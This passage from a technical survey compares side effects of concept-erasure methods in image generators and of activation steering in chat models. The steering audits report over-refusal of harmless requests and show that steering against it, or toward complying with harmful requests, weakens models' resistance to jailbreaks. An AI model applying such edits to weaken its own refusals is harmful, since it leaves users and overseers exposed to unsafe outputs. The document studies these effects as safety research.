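|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 | 22.33 | 6.93 |
| CARE, γ = 1 | 17.65 | 10.06 | 20.99 | 5.33 |
| CARE, γ = 0.2 | 17.19 | 6.53 | 21.59 | 5.09 |
| CARE, γ = 0.1 | 30.01 | 4.42 | 29.39 | 4.35 |

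When erasing Bruce Lee, CARE with γ = 0.2 nearly halved the change in pictures of Tom Cruise and removed slightly more of the target. The gate and the rank-one form stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from a better direction. At γ = 0.1, CARE protected the retained faces so strongly that it erased nothing.

Which concepts were retained again made a large difference. When the six retained concepts were closely related to Bruce Lee, the CLIP score rose to 22.88 and the FID for Tom Cruise to 9.98, because the protected directions included part of what distinguished the target. In a larger experiment, CARE had trouble erasing several targets at once. When it erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 in AdaVD's published results, although other concepts changed less with CARE.

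Those published results also make SPM's gate look weak. When AdaVD erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell to 20.3 and the FID for Pikachu was only 5.8. With SPM and its gate, the CLIP score was 23.9 and the FID was also 23.9. Both methods combine a gate with an edit along one direction, but SPM sets one strength for the whole prompt, while AdaVD sets a separate strength for each token at each layer. They also differ in other ways. Still, a broad comparison of "gated" with "linear" edits would hide these large differences between gated methods.

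### A gate for each patch of the picture

Gating on the prompt is a problem when the prompt names both a target and someone else. For "a portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", the gate should open for only one half of the picture. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun) therefore introduces GLoCE, which edits the image instead of the text, by acting on the vectors for individual patches inside the denoising network.

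GLoCE first generates a few pictures of the target and of a replacement, such as an unnamed person. From these it takes the main directions of the target's patch vectors, V_t, and of the replacement's, V_m, along with their averages μ_t and μ_m. In the layer they examined, patch vectors have 640 numbers, but a small number of directions captured most of the variation within a concept. The edit for a patch x is

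Px + b, with P = ηV_mV_mᵀ(I − V_tV_tᵀ) and b = ημ_m − Pμ_t

where η is a strength. It deletes the target's main directions, then keeps only what lies along the replacement's. The derivation starts from LEACE but aims at the replacement instead of the smallest possible change.

The gate is

s(x) = sigmoid(α(‖Vᵀ(x − β)‖² − γ))

and the output is (1 − s)x + s(Px + b). The columns of V are directions that distinguish the target from a generic concept such as "a celebrity", and β is that generic concept's average. Lee and colleagues set the threshold γ slightly above the typical maximum for similar people whom the model should keep. They make α so large that the gate is nearly an on-off switch.

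In this design, the gate alone protects retained concepts. Low rank keeps the edit small enough to store and to compute from a few samples, but it does not limit damage. An ordinary low-rank update leaves most directions unchanged. Here P itself has low rank, so if the gate were always open, the edit would map every patch onto the replacement's few directions and ruin nearly all pictures. This is not evidence against linear edits in general, because someone designing an edit without a gate would choose a linear map that changes images much less.

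In Lee and colleagues' examples with mixed prompts, edits meant to erase only one of two people often degraded the other as well when made with earlier methods, while GLoCE replaced the target's face and left the rest of the picture nearly intact. The earlier methods were ungated and mostly edited the cross-attention matrices, so GLoCE differed from them in both the form and the location of the edit. Testing a linear edit on the same patch vectors, with a direction chosen as carefully as CARE's, would separate the effects of form and location.

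## Audits of side effects in language and image models

Audits take existing editing methods largely as published and measure what else each one changes. They aren't designed to vary the form of the edit, so they are weaker evidence about its effect than the comparisons above, but they check a wider range of behaviors for damage. Near damage affects behaviors that resemble the target, such as refusing harmful requests after an edit meant to reduce over-refusal. Distant damage affects unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. In Wolf and colleagues' analysis, gentle steering does little distant damage, so general exams could miss harm to behaviors close to the target.

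### Steering against over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity, or the absence of side effects, into three kinds:

- general specificity, when fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact;
- control specificity, when closely related behavior stays intact;
- robust specificity, when that related behavior also survives a change in the inputs, such as a jailbreak.

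Of the 12 earlier steering studies listed, eight measured general specificity, two measured control specificity at least in part, and none measured robust specificity.

In their main test, they steered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They computed each edit from 256 examples and applied it at one layer and one token position. Four of the five methods add a vector. DiffMean uses the difference between average activations, LinearProbe uses the weights of a classifier, SSV trains the vector to make the desired answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines the objectives of LinearProbe and SSV. The fifth method, PartialOR, projects out a direction for false refusals after reducing its overlap with the direction for justified ones.

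The table averages their results over the four models and gives changes in percentage points. "Familiar" requests come from the same dataset as the training examples, and "new" ones come from a different dataset.

| Method | Familiar harmless requests answered | New harmless requests answered | MMLU score | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
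| DiffMean | +17.0 | +24.8 | −2.3 | −2.5 | −18.8 |
| LinearProbe | +15.0 | +27.5 | −2.0 | −4.3 | −16.0 |
| SSV | +9.5 | −1.3 | −11.3 | +1.8 | −12.3 |
| ReFT-r1 | +14.5 | +21.3 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −16.8 |
| PartialOR | +13.3 | +35.0 | −0.3 | +1.8 | −14.0 |

A general exam would reveal side effects only for SSV, mostly because of a 29-point drop on one model. Plain harmful requests reveal little more. With jailbreaks, however, every method reduced the rate of safe responses on every model, by 5 to 30 points. The largest drop was with LinearProbe on Llama-3.1-8B, from 55% to 25%.

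Goyal and Daumé attribute this to overlap in the hidden states. When they plotted the two main directions of variation, harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests, so a push toward compliance affected both. A richer edit might still separate the two using the thousands of directions the plot leaves out.

Methods with larger intended effects mostly did more damage. DiffMean increased answers to familiar requests the most and reduced resistance to jailbreaks the most, while SSV had the smallest effect on both. PartialOR, the projection, fits this pattern on familiar requests. On new requests, it increased answers the most but reduced jailbreak resistance less than three of the four vectors did. This advantage may not come from projecting, because PartialOR also chooses its direction differently.

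SSV's results changed with its training data, even though its functional form stayed the same. The original data included harmful requests paired with refusals, to protect justified refusals. When Goyal and Daumé left those examples out, SSV's gain on familiar requests rose from 9.5 to 16.3 points, and its loss under jailbreaks rose from 12.3 to 22.5 points. The results for the other three added vectors hardly changed.

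### Steering toward the supplied text

The same methods had a similar side effect when Goyal and Daumé used them for a different target, steering the models to answer from a supplied passage when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, a model asked who won the 1994 US college basketball championship should answer "Duke" if the passage names Duke, although Arkansas won.

Every method made the models follow such passages more often, by 8 to 27 points. Accuracy changed by at most 7 points without a passage, but fell by 10 to 25 points with an irrelevant one, such as a passage about the 1996 champion. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%. On each model, the projection did about as much damage as the added vectors.

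The edits seem to have made the models rely on passages in general. An edit that first checked whether the passage answers the question might avoid this, but none of the five methods checks this.

### Effects across many safety behaviors

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested for side effects on 17 datasets covering behaviors from flattery to moral judgment. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to hallucinate less, to show less bias, or to comply with harmful requests. Steering toward compliance is the reverse of a safety edit, but it shows which behaviors change along with refusal.

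Their measure of damage, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change in score over all datasets outside the target, so improvements count as much as losses of the same size. If four scores change by −10, 2, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(104/4), or about 5.1.

Social behaviors, such as flattering users or trying to prolong conversations, degraded the most, by up to 76%. Average entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Some effects had no consistent direction. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Making Llama and Qwen comply with harmful requests made them less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewording it.

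Two of the five methods use projection. DIM projects out a direction at every layer, while ACE does so at one layer and adds a constant. The other three methods add vectors, with CAA and PCA doing so at one layer and LAT at several. Siu and colleagues divided each method's effect on the target by its entanglement. A negative ratio means the target moved the wrong way.

| Target | Projection (DIM, ACE) | Added vectors (CAA, PCA, LAT) |
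|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 4.5 to 9.4 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Hallucinate less | −1.0 to 1.2 | −0.8 to 1.7 |
| Show less bias | 2.0 to 6.8 | −0.4 to 8.7 |

Projection did far better on compliance but had no advantage on the other targets. A ratio near zero may also mean only that the steering barely worked. Every projection also differs from each added vector in more than form. ACE and CAA both start from a difference of averages, but they use different prompts and act on different tokens. ACE and PCA use the same prompts and tokens but find their directions differently.

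Adding a gate provided a better test of form. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded candidate edits that changed the model's outputs too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They then replaced the filter with a gate based on CAST, the on-off method described earlier. For compliance, the gate preserved the full effect on the target and reduced entanglement to near the level seen with the filter.

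The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because bias questions resemble the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold. Even with a gate, steering Llama against hallucination made it more biased and led it to answer some harmful requests.

Counts of side effects can overstate the number of separate problems. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found statistically significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the behavior pairs it tested. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed nine. Many of these effects reflected a single shift between elaborate and terse answers, and about half remained when the analysis removed that shift.

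### How much steering a model tolerates

An audit of a single method can show how damage varies when the form of the edit stays the same. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Raj steered seven behaviors up and down in each model, giving 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. The behaviors included flattery, refusal, hallucination and willingness to accept correction.

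For each combination, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then the strength with the largest effect that kept within a limit the losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). To allow for sampling error, the lower end of each exam's 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit. If no strength qualified, the model stayed unsteered. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

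| Allowed loss on each exam | Combinations steered | Still shifted the behavior | Still within the limit | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages count only combinations that Raj steered. Of all 56 combinations, only 16% had a setting that passed both tests at the strictest limit. Some failures may be sampling noise, since one percentage point on a 1,500-question exam is 15 answers.

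The limits protected only the abilities that Raj had chosen to check. At the three-point limit, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and just 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a decline. At the same limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Larger pushes tended to add more prediction error on this text, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

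This is distant damage, and Goyal and Daumé saw almost none of it in mathematics. They steered at one token position, while Raj's steering began at the start of the answer and could cover many tokens. This may explain the different results, since one error can spoil a long calculation.

Raj also tested whether overlap between steering vectors predicts spillover. At seven depths in each model, Raj steered one behavior with a push equal to 20% of the hidden state's typical length and measured the effect on the other six, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The cosine between two steering vectors weakly predicted the direction of spillover (rank correlation 0.29). When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation fell to 0.04, so the cosine barely predicted the size of spillover.

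Kozlowski and colleagues found proportional spillover in Gemma for simple scales of word meaning. For whole behaviors, how later layers process the push probably matters more. Spillover in Raj's data varied with depth, averaging 3.6 percentage points about 42% of the way through the model and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths.

### Erasing objects from an image generator

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of erasing concepts from image generators, using 79 everyday objects. Each object has 64 prompts, such as "car" and "small red wooden car". Once "car" is erased, the model should not draw a car for any of the 64 prompts, but it should still be able to draw a bus. They generated four pictures per prompt and used image-recognition models to check what appeared.

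They edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two closed-form methods (UCE and RECE), two trained methods (ESD and AdvUnlearn), MACE (which merges trained LoRAs by formula), and SPM (the gated rank-one adapter). The first two result columns show how often the requested object appeared. The last column shows how often a retained object took on an attribute meant for the erased one.

| Method | Erased objects and variants | Retained objects | Attribute moved |
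|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

UCE did the least damage. ESD also fine-tunes cross-attention layers, but it removed slightly less than UCE and preserved 13 points less. How the editor computes the change therefore seems to matter more than the form of the change. SPM removed and preserved the least despite its gate. At similar levels of removal, RECE's closed-form edit preserved only about three points more than AdvUnlearn's trained edit.

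Damage was worse for concepts closer to the target. In one example, Saha and colleagues erased "cup" with four of the methods, all of which left cups in 8% to 10% of pictures. The success rate for "wine glass" fell from 91% to 47% with UCE, 45% with RECE, 43% with MACE and 41% with SPM. These results differ by at most six points, but even the smallest drop was 44 points. This is only one pair of objects, but it compares closed-form, LoRA and gated edits that removed the target about equally well.

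Removal was weakest for more distant members of the target category. After researchers erased "vehicle", every edited model still drew a vehicle more than 91% of the time when prompts named a particular kind, such as a car. In seven of the 11 categories tested, the rate was above 80% for every method. This counts as failure if the editor meant to remove everything the word covers, but not if the editor meant to remove only the word. *EMMA* (2025), another benchmark, reports a similar weakness. MACE's removal score for objects fell from 98.6 when prompts named the object to 70.5 when they described it at length.

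Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that could no longer draw benches drew a wooden bird. Similarity to the target doesn't predict this kind of damage, because an attribute can move to any object that shares a prompt with the target.

### How the replacement changes the damage

Bui, Vu and colleagues (*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2025) tested how the choice of replacement for an erased concept affects other concepts. They used 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and counted how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right concept.

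Replacing a target with an empty prompt mainly damaged other concepts in the target's group. Erasing "English springer" sharply reduced the model's ability to draw other spaniels and setters but had little effect on trucks or churches. Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The model got worse at drawing bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes whichever concept was erased. The original model drew these correctly only about 60% to 80% of the time, so weakly learned concepts may be fragile even when they are far from the target.

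Next, they changed only the replacement. A synonym did the least damage but often failed to erase the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt, and a general term such as "dog" still harmed other breeds. A close relative worked best, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer".

They built this finding into a training method called AGE. Let ε(c) be the original model's output for prompt c, and ε′(c) the edited model's. For target e and replacement t, the loss is

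‖ε′(e) − ε(t)‖² + λ‖ε′(t) − ε(t)‖²

The first term makes the target look like the replacement, and the second keeps the replacement unchanged. AGE alternates between adjusting the replacement to increase this loss and adjusting the model to reduce it. Increasing the first term steers the search for a replacement away from synonyms, while increasing the second steers it toward the concepts that the edit disturbs most, which are usually the target's neighbors.

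Bui and colleagues erased five object classes at once and tried to preserve five others. Three methods, CA, AP and AGE, removed the targets about equally well, in 96% to 97% of pictures. The retained objects remained recognizable in 66.5% of pictures with CA, 79.9% with AP and 95.6% with AGE, compared with 97.6% before editing. All three methods fine-tune the model, so the 29-point gap between CA and AGE comes from their objectives and training procedures. With MACE, the retained objects were recognizable in 72.8% of pictures.

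AGE's advantage shrank in a harder test that erased all 25 concepts together. The similar concepts here include a Chihuahua for the dogs and a tractor for the trucks. The figures for retained concepts are averages of Bui and colleagues' results by category.

| Method | Targets removed | Similar concepts retained | Unrelated concepts retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| ESD | 78.3% | 61.2% | 77.5% |
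| AGE, replacements from common English words | 80.2% | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| AGE, replacements from hand-picked words | 68.6% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| AGE, replacements from ImageNet classes | 65.6% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| UCE | 100% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

With one word list, AGE removed about as much as ESD and preserved only slightly more. With the other two, it preserved much more but removed less. ESD lost about 36 points on similar concepts and 19 on unrelated ones, so damage was still worse near the targets but no longer confined to them.

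Saha and colleagues found widespread damage even when erasing one concept at a time. Objects that should have been retained appeared 25 to 39 points less often on average, although most of them have little in common with the target. The two audits used different prompts and different ways of recognizing objects, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Why the rankings change

UCE preserved retained objects best in Saha and colleagues' audit but worst in Bui and colleagues' test, which erased 25 concepts. UCE had the same linear form in both studies, but the number of targets differed, and its settings for removal and preservation may have differed too. In the 25-concept test, UCE got a perfect removal score but left almost nothing else recognizable, which suggests that the edit was far too strong.

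When Bui and colleagues erased one artist's style at a time, UCE was again among the better methods. The table shows CLIP scores for the erased and retained styles:

| Method | Erased style (lower is better) | Retained styles (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 21.6 | 30.1 |
| AGE | 22.4 | 30.5 |
| ESD | 23.6 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 24.5 | 30.9 |
| CA | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| MACE | 28.0 | 31.5 |

AP, AGE, UCE and MACE follow a single trade-off in which methods that remove less preserve more. These four include trained, closed-form and merged-LoRA edits, so edit strength could explain much of the difference in damage between them. ESD and CA do worse than this trade-off would predict, even though they are trained, like AP and AGE.

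None of these audits can isolate the effect of functional form. UCE and SPM, for instance, differ in whether a formula or training sets the weights, how they protect other concepts, whether they have a gate, and how strong they are. Comparing the methods at equal removal would control for strength but not for the other differences.
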